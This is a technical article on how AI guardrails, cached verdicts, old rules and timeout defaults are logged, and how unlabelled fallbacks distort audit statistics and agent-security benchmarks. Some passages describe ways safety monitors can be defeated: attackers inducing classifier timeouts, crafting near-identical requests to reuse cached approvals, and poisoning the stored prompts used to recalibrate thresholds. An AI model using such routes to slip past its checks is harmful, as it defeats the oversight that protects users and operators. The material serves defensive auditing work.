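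The design still depends on the calling code to use it correctly. Zeph's result type has a helper function, `should_block()`, which returns "false" for an error even when the setting is fail-closed. To respect the setting, the calling code must also call a second function, `error_should_block()`. Code that called only `should_block()` would let every failed check through, which is the original problem the type was meant to prevent.

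Zeph also reports one kind of failure as a flagged text. A comment in its code lists an unparseable response as an `Error`, but the function that reads the model's replies returns `Flagged` for it. The reason given in the code is that if the model does not reply in the required format, the text it was checking may have manipulated it. Treating such a reply as suspicious is a defensible default, but the count of flagged texts then mixes detected attacks with replies that were merely garbled. A reader of the individual results could separate them, because the stated reason for an unparseable reply begins with "unrecognized classifier response".

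Zeph's guardrail also cuts long texts to a fixed number of characters, so the model reads only the beginning. If the model finds nothing wrong there, its verdict is real for that part only, but the result is an ordinary `Safe`, and only a debugging message records the cut. An error type would not help here, because the model ran, replied in time and used the right format.

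## When is a cached verdict or an old rule still a valid decision?

No check failed when the newsletter and the price list went out, but the newsletter's verdict was a week old, and the price list's verdict came from a rule older than the current pricing policy. An investigator needs to know whether those decisions were still valid that morning.

A decision can also depend on an outdated threshold even when the log shows that the classifier scored the email live. If the company has replaced the model since somebody chose the threshold of 0.8, that number may no longer separate risky emails from harmless ones.

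### Reusing a verdict for the same text

The simplest cache requires an exact match. The safety service computes a short fingerprint of the email, called a hash, and stores the classifier's verdict under it. If an email with the same hash arrives later, the service returns the stored verdict. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the service can't reuse a verdict for different text. The first version of *AgentTrust* had this kind of cache to avoid repeated model calls for the same content.

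An exact match can still give a wrong verdict if the right verdict depends on something the cache key omits. Suppose the key covers the text of an email but not its recipients. An employee sends a customer list to the legal department, and the classifier allows it. When the same text later goes to a competitor, the cache finds the hash and returns "allow". Adding the recipients to the key would prevent this, although the cache would then find fewer matches.

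For some actions, no key of this sort is enough. *AgentTrust* gives the example of `kubectl get secret`, a command that reads stored credentials from a cluster of servers. An engineer may run it to repair a failing program, and an attacker may run it to steal the credentials. The two uses differ only in purpose, so anything computed from the text of the command is the same for both.

### Reusing a verdict for similar text

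The newsletter's verdict came from a similarity cache. Such a cache converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the closest stored text and reuses that text's verdict if the similarity is above a threshold.

Similarly worded requests can need different results. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of one customer asking how to pause a subscription and another asking how to cancel it. They tested how often a cache of chatbot answers makes such mistakes on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. With a loose similarity threshold of 0.80, the cache served a wrong answer on 11.4% of the prompts and 34.3% of the queries. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced these figures to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache then answered only 36% of the prompts and 11% of the queries, down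 from almost 100% and 86%.

These are error rates for answers, not safety verdicts, and there are reasons to expect fewer errors with verdicts. A verdict has only a few possible values, so two requests that need different answers often deserve the same verdict. For example, requests to pause and to cancel a subscription need different answers, but both are harmless. Xin and Abouelseoud also found that their benchmarks overstate the errors. After a person checked a sample of the close matches that the benchmarks counted as wrong, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that the cached answer was fine to reuse in more than 80% of such matches.

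*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 3,225 pairs of requests to test what happens when circumstances change between one request and the next, for example because the user has lost an authorization, a tool is in a different state, or a refusal is no longer appropriate. With a plain cache that had a similarity threshold of 0.70, 21.2% of the reused responses were unsafe, and at 0.90, 10.4% were. When an attacker had written requests to match a stored entry, all of them triggered unsafe reuse at 0.70, and 23.4% did at 0.90. Pan and colleagues also built a cache that lists the conditions under which each stored response is safe and compares them with the new request. This reduced the unsafe share on the ordinary pairs to below 0.5%, and the cache still supplied safe responses for about 40% of requests, roughly as many as the plain cache did at 0.90.

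*AgentTrust* tests cached verdicts on 98 agent actions whose safety mostly depends on intent. Copying the verdict from the most similar earlier action was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always guessing the most common verdict. Restricting the cache to its closest matches helped little, and accuracy stayed below 95% at every setting. The closest match to a harmful action is often a harmless action that looks almost the same. For instance, an agent may upload either a finished program or a file of passwords to the company's approved storage.

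The test set was built to mix harmful actions with such twins, so it is close to a worst case, and the paper calls the result "one corpus, not a proof". A cache of newsletter verdicts would surely do better. But the classifier is there to stop attackers rather than the newsletter's normal readers, and an attacker who knows about the cache would try to produce twins.

AgentTrust instead shows the judge model similar earlier cases and lets it decide the new one. This raised accuracy from 70% to 84% when the stored cases were limited to verdicts on which two judges had agreed. Without that filter, accuracy reached only 72%, partly because the stored cases then included the judge's own mistakes. The result could fairly be logged as a live evaluation, but the log should also list the earlier cases the judge was shown, since a wrong verdict in one of them may have changed the new one.

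### A reused approval is a new decision

The payroll figures went out on a manager's approval from the previous spring. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a test for when a system may reuse a human decision like this. Their design covers steps that nobody can easily undo, such as publishing a translation or merging an agent's code into a product. It permits reuse only under three conditions:

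- The governing policy has the same version as when the person decided.
- The material under review is the same, after software has removed differences that don't matter, such as the style of line endings.
- The earlier reviewer's credentials are sufficient for the new decision, and a check shows that they are still valid.

If any condition fails, a person must review the case again. The payroll approval could fail all three. Since last spring, the company may have rewritten its policy, the figures have changed, and the manager may have changed jobs.

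Even when all three conditions hold, the system must record a new authorization rather than point to the old approval. In the paper's words, "a cache hit creates a new authorization event". The new record contains hashes of the current material, the policy version, the position of the original decision in the log, the version of the software that judged the two cases equivalent, and the result of the credentials check. A separate component, the only one that holds the password or key needed for the action, checks this record before it acts.

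The original decision must come from a person or from an automatic rule that the policy permits, and it may not itself be a reused decision. Otherwise, a similarity cache could pass a verdict from issue to issue of the newsletter for a year, because each issue closely resembles the one before. By then the text might have little in common with the only issue that the classifier read.

For the office assistant, a record along these lines might look like this:

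```
09:14:07  send_email  weekly newsletter
          classifier         not run
          cached verdict     allow (similarity 0.96, minimum 0.95)
          cache key          body text, without recipients
          original decision  no. 48213, live classifier, 7 days old
          policy version     31 then, 31 now
          mail gateway       sent
```

The entry shows what the cache compared and what it ignored. The original decision's number lets an investigator find last week's newsletter and compare the two. Web caches can already report a hit in HTTP's standard Cache-Status header, but the policy version is specific to decisions like these.

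Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated how much work reuse would save by replaying about 271,000 recorded human decisions. They required exact matches on a key chosen for each type of work:

| Type of work | Reviews that reuse would have avoided | Reused decisions that differed from the person's, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approving agents' code | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Correcting machine translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
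| Accepting writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The code key was strict and included the proposed change and the test results. The key for writing suggestions included only the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy version, which apparently left out much of what the writers were judging. With this key, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's actual decision. These differences are not necessarily errors, because people also disagree with one another and with themselves. The replay could not test the third condition on real data because the public records do not contain reviewers' credentials.

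### Old rules and old permission lists

A rule gives the same verdict on its thousandth day as on its first, and nothing in its output reveals that the policy behind it has changed. To expose the supplier rule, the log would need to state which policy version the rule was written for and which version was in force when the email left:

```
09:14:11  send_email  price list to supplier
          supplier rule      allow (rule version 3, for policy 30)
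          policy in force    31
          mail gateway       sent
```

An auditor can use the mismatch to decide which entries to look at. It doesn't prove that the email should have stayed in the office, because policy 31 may have changed only the parking rules.

Naming the rule in each record also helps when the rule was too broad from the start. In the translation replay, Bindschaedler and colleagues added a rule that skipped human review for short passages from low-risk sources. The rule avoided a further 8.2% of reviews, but in about 63% of those cases its decision differed from the human reviewer's. They could trace the extra disagreements to this rule because each record identified what made the decision.

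A rule can also be current on one server and out of date on another. Google met this problem in Zanzibar, the system that decides who may open what in services such as Drive and Calendar. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) call it the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*. An access control list (ACL) names the people who may use something. The problem arises when a system ignores the order of changes to these lists, or when "we apply old ACLs to new content" (quoted in Sohan, *Beware of the New Enemy Problem*).

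For example, a manager removes a contractor from a shared folder at 10:00 and adds next year's salary plan to the folder at 10:01. A server that still holds the 9:59 copy of the access list would let the contractor open the plan. That copy was correct for the files in the folder at 9:59 but never for the plan, which was added after the contractor lost access. The permission check would run properly, so the log would contain an ordinary "allow".

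Zanzibar prevents this with a version token (a "zookie"). According to ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar*, an application that saves new content requests a permission check from Zanzibar and receives a token containing the current time. The application stores the token with the content and sends it with each later request to view that content. According to Aserto, Zanzibar must then use permission data from after the time in the token. For the salary plan, the server would have to obtain a list newer than 10:01 before answering.

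The token requires a list recent enough for the content in question, not necessarily the latest one. A copy from this morning is acceptable for a document nobody has changed since last year. The office assistant could do something similar by attaching the current policy version to each price list when an employee saves it. A rule written for an earlier policy version could then no longer clear that file by itself.

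### A current rule on a changed model

Many rules, such as "block if the score is above 0.8", depend on the model that produces the score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when the model changes and the rule stays the same.

Shire and Kim studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe scores each prompt and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers trained each probe on one version of a public model and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor, kept the same probe and threshold, and measured again. They ran 18 such tests on 16 model updates.

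In ten tests the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. The worst case was the update from the basic version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, which raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. The remaining seven tests showed smaller changes.

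Eight of the eleven large changes came from the first nine tests, most of which compared a base model with its instruction-following version. The other nine tests mainly compared models that already follow instructions, and three of them showed large changes. A company with a working product is more likely to face this second kind of update. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because they also presented the prompts differently in the two groups.

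AUROC, a common quality measure, did not reveal any of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it never moved by more than 0.0058 in the 18 tests. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order of the prompts stays the same and so does AUROC, but more harmless prompts lie above the fixed threshold.

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a threshold T is

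1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and it flags about 9%.

Shire and Kim turned this formula into a test that needs no new labelled data. The company keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates whether the expected share of these prompts that would be flagged has doubled or halved. Because a probe can read any of a model's layers, they tried the test on 156 combinations of update and layer. It caught 91.8% of the combinations with a large change, compared with 1.9% for a test based on AUROC, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others.

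Choosing a new threshold on the same stored prompts brought the share of harmless prompts flagged back to within about 2% of its target in all nine of the first group's tests. But tampering with the stored prompts can defeat this repair. When the researchers put ten carefully chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

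The assistant's classifier reads emails directly and is not a probe, but it runs the same risk if its supplier updates the model and the company keeps the threshold of 0.8. Recording the decision source as "live evaluation" would be accurate but would not reveal the problem. The log would also need the score, the threshold, the model version that produced the score, and the version for which the threshold was set. The company could later use the scores to work out which emails a corrected threshold would have stopped.

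### What it costs to block everything old

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the drawbacks of an obvious response to these problems, which is to reject any decision made before the latest change. They looked at agents that read data, plan an action, and carry it out a moment later, when the data may have changed. For example, an agent might plan to put a tested copy of a dataset into use. If the copy fails a new test before the agent acts, the action has become unsafe. If somebody only adds a note to the audit file, the record also gets a new version number, but the action is as safe as before.

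Zheng and colleagues set up sixteen operations of this kind on a real database and made changes at the worst possible moment, just before the agent's action took effect. They compared several guards, which are checks that run at the moment of the action:

| What the guard does | Harmless changes after which it blocked | Actions safely completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
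| Blocks if anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Blocks if this item's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Checks again the facts that make the action safe | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action in this test, but the two that reacted only to age or version also stopped many safe ones. The percentages depend on the researchers' mix of harmful and harmless changes. In a separate test with changes at random times, a guard that checked version numbers needlessly blocked 4.8% of actions when one change in ten was harmless, and 45.5% when seven in ten were. In an office, where most file edits are harmless, the higher figure is probably more realistic.

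Rechecking facts works only if somebody has listed the right ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five more dangers that were not on the guard's list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the guard let all five through. The cruder guard on version numbers caught three of them because those changes also altered the item's version, so a version number can still warn of dangers that nobody thought to list. A guard that took its permissions from an out-of-date cache missed revoked permissions, just as the server with the 9:59 list would.

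The version number must also come from a reliable source. In one variant, the guard relied on the version that the language model wrote into its request, and unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its requests, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the item's new version. When the surrounding software recorded the version as the item was read, no unsafe action got through. It makes sense for software, rather than the supervised model, to fill in the version fields in a log too.

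Safety verdicts are harder to recheck than database records. Nobody can list the facts that led a classifier to clear last week's newsletter, so the closest equivalent is to run the classifier again, which loses the computation the cache saved. But if the log records ages and versions, an auditor can recheck only the emails for which the policy or the model has changed since the original decision. In the morning log, the auditor would recheck the price list but not the newsletter.

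## How far do unlabelled fallbacks distort audit statistics?

Rechecking individual emails is slow, so auditors mostly work with totals. They calculate the share of requests a check blocked last month and compare it with earlier months or another product. If the log stores failure defaults as ordinary verdicts, the totals mix them with the check's own conclusions.

### Two rates in one

Let f be the share of requests that received the failure default. The check judged all the others, and the live block rate is the share of those that it blocked. Let d be 0 if the default is fail-open and 1 if it is fail-closed. Out of N requests, the check blocks (1 − f) × N × the live block rate, and the default blocks f × N × d. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that an auditor would calculate from the log:

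observed block rate = (1 − f) × live block rate + f × d

An invented chatbot shows how large the effect can be. All its figures are illustrative. It receives 100,000 requests in a month, and 2% of them violate the company's policy. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests. If the classifier always answers, it blocks 1,800 of the 2,000 violations and 980 of the 98,000 harmless requests, which is 2.78% of the total. The other two columns show what happens if it times out on 10% of requests, regardless of their content:

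| | No timeouts | 10% timeouts, fail-open | 10% timeouts, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed block rate | 2.78% | 2.50% | 12.50% |
| Missed violations | 200 | 380 | 180 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 980 | 882 | 10,682 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 65% | 65% | 15% |

The fail-open default lowers the block rate by only 0.28 percentage points but nearly doubles the number of missed violations. With the fail-closed default, the chatbot misses slightly fewer violations than before, but most of the requests it now blocks are harmless.

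An auditor who did not know about the timeouts could easily misread either block rate. The classifier would also block 2.50% of requests if it never timed out and violations had fallen from 2.0% to 1.7% of requests, so the auditor could mistake the fault for an improvement. A rate of 12.50% would also fit a rise in violations to about 13%, which the auditor could take for a wave of attacks.

An auditor cannot calculate f from the observed block rate alone, because the formula has two unknowns. With a fail-open default, a rate of 2.50% fits both a classifier that always answers and blocks 2.50% of requests, and one that fails on half of them and blocks 5% of the rest. With a fail-closed default, every failure adds a block, so an observed rate of 12.50% means that the classifier failed on at most 12.50% of requests. Fail-open failures add no blocks, so the classifier with an observed rate of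 2.50% could have failed on as many as 97.5% of requests.

Changes can also nearly cancel out in the block rate. Suppose attackers become more active, so that violations rise from 2% to 2.8% of requests, and the extra load makes the classifier time out on 20% of all requests. Under a fail-open default, the observed block rate rises only from 2.78% to 2.79%, but missed violations rise from 200 to about 780.

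If the log labels the defaults, the auditor can count them and solve the formula for the live block rate:

live block rate = (observed block rate − f × d) / (1 − f)

For the chatbot, this gives 2.78% under either default, so the auditor can see that the classifier has not changed. Cached verdicts, standing approvals and old rules would each add a term to the formula, equal to that source's share of requests multiplied by its block rate.

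### When timeouts are not random

The number of violations that got through cannot be calculated from the live block rate alone, because it depends on which requests timed out. The table assumes that violations timed out at the same rate as other requests, which puts 200 of the 2,000 violations among the timeouts. But an attacker who can cause timeouts will make a larger share of the violations time out.

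Suppose the 10,000 timeouts contain 600 of the 2,000 violations. The classifier then judges only 1,400 violations and catches 1,260, so under a fail-open default 740 of the 2,000 get through. The observed block rate falls further, to 2.15%. This is lower than any block rate in the table, even though more violations get through than in any of its columns.

Unlabelled defaults also make the classifier look worse than it is. If auditors hand-labelled a sample of the month's requests and compared their labels with the log, they would find that the system had blocked 81% of violations with random timeouts and 63% with non-random ones. They would probably report this as the classifier's catch rate. The company might then replace a model that catches 90% of the violations it examines, when the remedy is more servers or a longer time limit.

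With labels, the auditors could sample the timeouts alone. In a sample of 500, they would expect about 10 violations if timeouts occurred at random, and about 30 if the timeouts contained 600 violations in total. That difference is large enough to detect, and reviewing 500 requests is manageable.

### A benchmark that scored broken runs as secure

Evaluations have the same problem, because the program that scores a test must record something even when the test breaks down. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public benchmark, gives an AI agent a task and adds a tool whose description contains an attacker's instruction. ASB counts the attack as successful if the attacker's goal appears in the transcript and as failed otherwise, even if the run crashed before the agent did anything. For crashed runs, this works like a default with d = 0, so the published attack success rate is (1 − f) times the rate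 among the runs that worked.

Bounite and Iklassov (2026) report an extreme case in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. ASB starts each conversation with two system messages, but some models accept only one, so the researchers had changed ASB's software to merge them. They then mistakenly launched four runs without that change on two such models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, so none reached a model. ASB still reported an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible security score, for all four runs.

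A rate of exactly 0% might make a careful researcher suspicious, but partial failures are harder to notice. Bounite and Iklassov rescored the affected runs with a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases that had failed to measure anything:

| Runs | Inconclusive cases | Attack success, scored by ASB | Attack success among conclusive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, 2 runs | 100% | 0% | not measured |
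| Qwen3.5-9B, 2 runs | 100% | 0% | not measured |
| K2-Horizon-375B, 4 partial runs | 100% | 0% | not measured |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with a defence, 1 run | 17.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 1 run | 4.0% | 18.0% | 18.8% |

The Mistral-Nemo row follows the formula, since 82.2% of 36.5% is 30.0%. The defence in that run, called delimiters, puts markers around the user's task so that the agent can tell it apart from an attacker's text. With this defence, the model's message format rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. ASB reported that attacks succeeded in 30.0% of cases with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to make no difference.

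Bounite and Iklassov compared only the 320 cases that had reached the model in all four relevant runs, two with the defence and two without. Attack success was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it, an apparent increase that the failed requests had hidden.

The increase is less certain than the scoring error. ASB's verdicts also depend on the random seed that Python uses to order some lists, which should be irrelevant but can change where the attacker's tool appears. The researchers attribute an effect to a defence only if it exceeds what such changes could produce in the worst case, and this increase did not. However, they ran two seeds, and every combination made by choosing one seed's result for each case still showed an increase.

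A scorer like ASB's also wrongly rewards people trying to show that a defence works if the defence makes the server reject requests, because each rejection counts as a stopped attack.

### What a third verdict costs

A third verdict requires a rule for what counts as inconclusive. Bounite and Iklassov apply the verdict to server errors, rejected requests, crashes of the testing software, and runs that ended before the agent could act. They do not apply it when the agent ran normally but used no tool. In that case the attack did fail, although the agent may also have been useless.

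The second situation is common enough to need its own statistic. Another ASB defence wraps a warning around the task. With Mistral-Nemo, it stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it, but in 76 of them the agent made no tool call and only wrote out plans. The share of cases in which the agent used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. In the cases where the agent still acted, the defence cut attack success from 32.8% to 11.9%. Marking all the inactive runs as inconclusive would have hidden how much of the agent's work the defence had stopped.

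The main drawback of a third verdict is that the results then hold only for the conclusive cases. The 35.6% figure describes 320 cases, and the other 80 may differ. If the cases that the message format rejected were harder to attack, the defended agent's true rate over all 400 would be lower.

One remedy is to calculate how much the inconclusive cases could change the result. In one run with delimiters, 120 of 400 attacks succeeded and 71 were inconclusive. The success rate is 30.0% if all 71 would have failed and 47.8% if all would have succeeded. Without delimiters, only four cases were inconclusive, so the range is about 30.5% to 31.5%. Delimiters could therefore have lowered attack success by up to 1.5 percentage points or raised it by up to 17.3. An increase seems more likely, but the bounds alone do not prove it.

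*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judge models give the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions, addresses the same problem in comparisons between judges. It compares judges on the items that all of them answered under both wordings, because a judge that refused the difficult items would otherwise have an easier test than one that answered everything. It also reports a much harsher figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

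The benchmark also shows that adding a third label does not help if the scoring treats it like the other two. A judge that refused every item would appear perfectly consistent, because each refusal would count as the same verdict. *JudgeSense* instead reports how often each judge refuses, and how often it answers under one wording but refuses under the other.

### Missing verdicts without an error

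A timeout or a crash at least produces an error that somebody could record. In other cases, the software receives a normal response but parses it incorrectly or finds no verdict in it.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a block rate of zero for a guard model that blocks almost everything in their tests. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. To save time, the researchers compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the guard's first token instead of letting it write out its answer, and counted a block if "unsafe" was higher. But this guard begins its answers with two line breaks, so both words had almost no probability in that position and the comparison was meaningless.

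In the formula, f was 1 and d was 0, although the guard had run and the software had reported no error. The researchers moved the reading to the correct position and now publish the two words' combined probability there for every run. A value well below 1 means the guard was about to write something else, so they treat it as a format failure rather than a result.

A refusal by a judge model can also pass unnoticed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese language model and its evaluation on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, in which a judge model, here Anthropic's Claude, scores answers from 1 to 10. On two of the six safety questions, Claude refused to score any model's answer, regardless of its content. Each refusal arrived as a successful response, and only the field giving the reason for stopping identified it as a refusal.

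The evaluation software left the two questions out and averaged the other four. Menezes and colleagues found the same gap in all eight earlier results files from this test. The averages were correct for the questions the judge had scored, but no report mentioned that the safety average covered only four of the six questions. The researchers fixed this by printing the number of scored questions beside each average and adding a count of refusals.

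The category has only six questions, so the two missing scores could change the averages considerably. On the four scored questions, the Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If the judge had scored all six, Manacá's average could have been anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 and Tucano2-qwen's from 6.8 to 9.8. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell which model would have scored higher. The researchers based their main safety result on a separate test of 218 items.

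The missing share can be far larger with weaker judges. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports a test of seven openly available models as judges of how safely chatbots handle users' psychological problems. Each judge had to write out its reasoning and then give its scores in a fixed format. Llama-3.1-8B produced readable scores for only 22% of items, so any average of its scores describes only that part of the test. Mistral-Nemo produced readable scores for 47% of items and Gemma-2-9B for 56%.

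However, a low inconclusive share doesn't prove that a judge is good. Three other models in the test followed the format but gave nearly every answer a high score. One caught 2% of the safety failures and the other two caught none. An auditor who chose a judge only because it always returned a readable verdict might well choose one of these three.

### Deciding without the evidence

A check can also return a verdict without the information it needs. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) measures how often this happens in CACE-Bench, a simulated system for screening credit applications. Each case needs evidence from several outside sources, such as company registries, and some of them may not respond. If a source needed for the conclusion is missing, the correct outcome is to pass the case to a person. The silent-decision rate is the share of these undecidable cases that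 the system decided anyway.

In the main run, 3,582 of 23,000 cases were undecidable. A version of the system that ignored whether its sources had responded decided 55.1% of them. With an added layer that reviews and repairs the first decisions, that share fell to 6.5%. The share of harmless cases wrongly flagged also fell, from 22.5% to 5.0%, as did the share of problem cases missed, from 15.3% to 3.5%.

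The improvement is weak evidence about real products, because all the data are synthetic and the simulation simply assumes that the repair layer detects each error with a probability of 85% and corrects each detected error with a probability of 92%. The definition is more useful than the numbers. The inconclusive share measures how often a check could not reach a proper verdict, and the silent-decision rate measures how often the system went ahead regardless. For the invented chatbot's timeouts, the silent-decision rate is 100% under either default, because the system turns every timeout into an allow or a block and never asks a person.

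### What to publish

For the chatbot with a fail-open default, a report by decision source would need only a few more numbers than the single rate of 2.50%:

| Decision source | Requests | Blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | 90,000 | 2,502 | 2.78% |
| Timeout default (allow) | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All requests | 100,000 | 2,502 | 2.50% |

The table shows the live block rate and the inconclusive share, which is 10%. From these, a reader can calculate the range of block rates possible if the classifier had always answered. The rate would be 2.50% if it had allowed all 10,000 timed-out requests and 12.50% if it had blocked them all. These match the rates in the earlier fail-open and fail-closed logs. An unlabelled log therefore gives one end of the possible range as the block rate, and the default determines which end.

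The same bounds apply to any rate. If x of n cases had the outcome of interest and u were inconclusive, the rate over all the cases lies between x/n and (x + u)/n. The distance between the bounds is u/n, the inconclusive share. When 1% of cases are inconclusive, the bounds are one percentage point apart, which rarely matters. At 20%, they may be too far apart to support any conclusion about a small difference between two products.

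*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives such a range for Gemini-Flash. The paper tests whether four judge models change their verdicts when researchers reword the safety policy without changing its meaning. Gemini-Flash changed its verdict in 7.6% of the 582 pairs where both replies were readable. The figure is 26.6% if every pair with an unreadable reply also counts as a change. The other three judges always returned readable replies, so each has a single figure.

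The lower figure leaves out the unreadable pairs. Counting them as unchanged, which is the best case, would reduce it to about 6%. Reports should therefore state whether a figure excludes the failures or assumes a favourable result for them.

Scorers that use a fail-closed default produce the opposite bias to ASB's. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels a result "unknown" if the judge fails or its reply remains unreadable, then scores it as a safety failure. This can make a model look less safe than it is. Keeping the "unknown" label allows readers to undo that scoring.

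The effect of how failures are counted varies between models in the same study, so a single percentage for the whole study can conceal it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measures how far a model's harmful-response rate moves when researchers change the wording of the judge's instructions. The judge's replies were unreadable in 4.6% of cases. On average over six models, the rate moved by 11.5 points if the researchers excluded those cases or counted them as safe, and by 13.7 points if they counted them as harmful. For GPT-4.1, counting them as harmful raised the movement from 2.1 points to 5.5.

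Bounds can be narrower if some failed runs still contain evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested how often AI agents damage a company database by comparing its contents before and after each run. If an agent had already made a forbidden change when the run crashed, Khurdi counted the run as damage. If it had changed nothing, the run counted as damage only in a separate upper bound. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on a task about reassigning customer cases, the main figure was 0 of 16 runs and the upper bound was 6 of 16.

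Khurdi had also decided in advance to reject and repeat any set of runs in which more than 20% ended in errors. Three sets exceeded that limit, and the paper discloses that Khurdi kept them without repeating them. Such a limit is sensible in an audit plan, provided that auditors set it before seeing which conclusion the results support.

Retries can also distort the statistics. Khurdi found that the testing software repeated a whole run up to five times after an error, each time with a new random seed, and kept only the last attempt. The errors disappeared from the count, and the remaining run was no longer an unbiased sample of the agent's behaviour, so Khurdi switched the retries off. *EviSafe* (2026), an evaluation of models that interpret images, handles retries more openly. Its software repeats requests that failed for temporary reasons, stores those that still fail in separate files,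 and excludes them from the published number of judged cases. It does not keep repeating requests that a provider's content inspection rejected. These rejections are unlikely to be random, because they probably fall more often on harmful material.

Researchers can disclose rare labelling failures in a single sentence. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa et al., 2026) studied whether methods that speed up language models weaken their refusals. It used Llama Guard 3 to label the models' answers and counted any unreadable label as safe, which is a fail-open default. Only one of 213,816 labels was unreadable. It consisted of the letter "m" followed by "unsafe", so the default probably turned a detected harm into a safe verdict, but one case could not affect the results.

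The count of unreadable labels does not include cases where the judge receives faulty input. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models, normally reasons before it writes a final answer, but at its fastest setting it produced no final answer in 162 of 1,416 responses, compared with 3 for the unmodified model. The judges received the model's whole output instead, and Llama Guard still returned a readable label. Potraghloo and colleagues report this number too, so readers can see that about 11% of the verdicts at that setting concern responses without a final answer.

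## What does an incident investigation lose when the source is missing?

Totals can tell an auditor that something is wrong with a check. An investigator usually starts from a single harmful decision and has to find out what to repair. Suppose the new address in the morning log belonged to a fraudster, who now has the customer file. The log says "allow", and the right repair depends on where that word came from:

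| Source of the "allow" | Repair | Other emails to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | Retrain the model or lower the threshold | Emails with similar content |
| Cached verdict | Delete the entry and add the missing facts to the cache key | Every email that reused the entry |
| Stale rule | Update or remove the rule | Everything the rule has allowed since the policy changed |
| Standing approval | Withdraw or narrow the approval | Everything sent under it |
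| Timeout default | Change the default, add servers or extend the time limit | Everything sent while the classifier was overloaded |

The file left because of a timeout, so retraining the classifier would not stop it from happening again. The investigators would also search for similar emails, when they should be checking what else left the office in the same few minutes.

Without a recorded source, investigators can easily blame the classifier for violations that were missed because of timeouts. For the invented chatbot with a fail-open default, random timeouts account for 200 of the 380 missed violations (53%), although only 10% of requests timed out. When attackers cause some of the timeouts, timeouts account for 600 of 740 missed violations (81%).

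### A score of zero

On 18 November 2025, a check failed at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and other software treated the numbers it produced as real judgments. The check was a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request to a website comes from a person or an automated program (a bot), not a guardrail for a language model. Website owners write their own rules to block or allow requests based on the model's score.

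Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1, for a request that is almost certainly automated, to 99, for one that almost certainly comes from a person. Scores from 1 to 29 mean the request is at least likely to be automated, while a score of 0 means the system did not evaluate it. A rule that blocks every score below 30 will therefore also block unevaluated requests, unless the website's owner has made an exception for them.

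According to Cloudflare's postmortem (Cloudflare, 2025), a change to database permissions made a query that builds the model's configuration file return duplicate rows. The file grew past the 200 features (traits of a request) that the software could accept. Cloudflare was then moving its customers from an older traffic-handling engine to a newer one. The newer engine crashed and returned error pages, while the older one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on the older engine who had rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", meaning their rules blocked real visitors.

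A customer who heard complaints from those visitors could reasonably have suspected that the rule was too strict. But lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 would have changed nothing, because zero is below both. The customer could have made an exception for zero, but Cloudflare had to replace the file.

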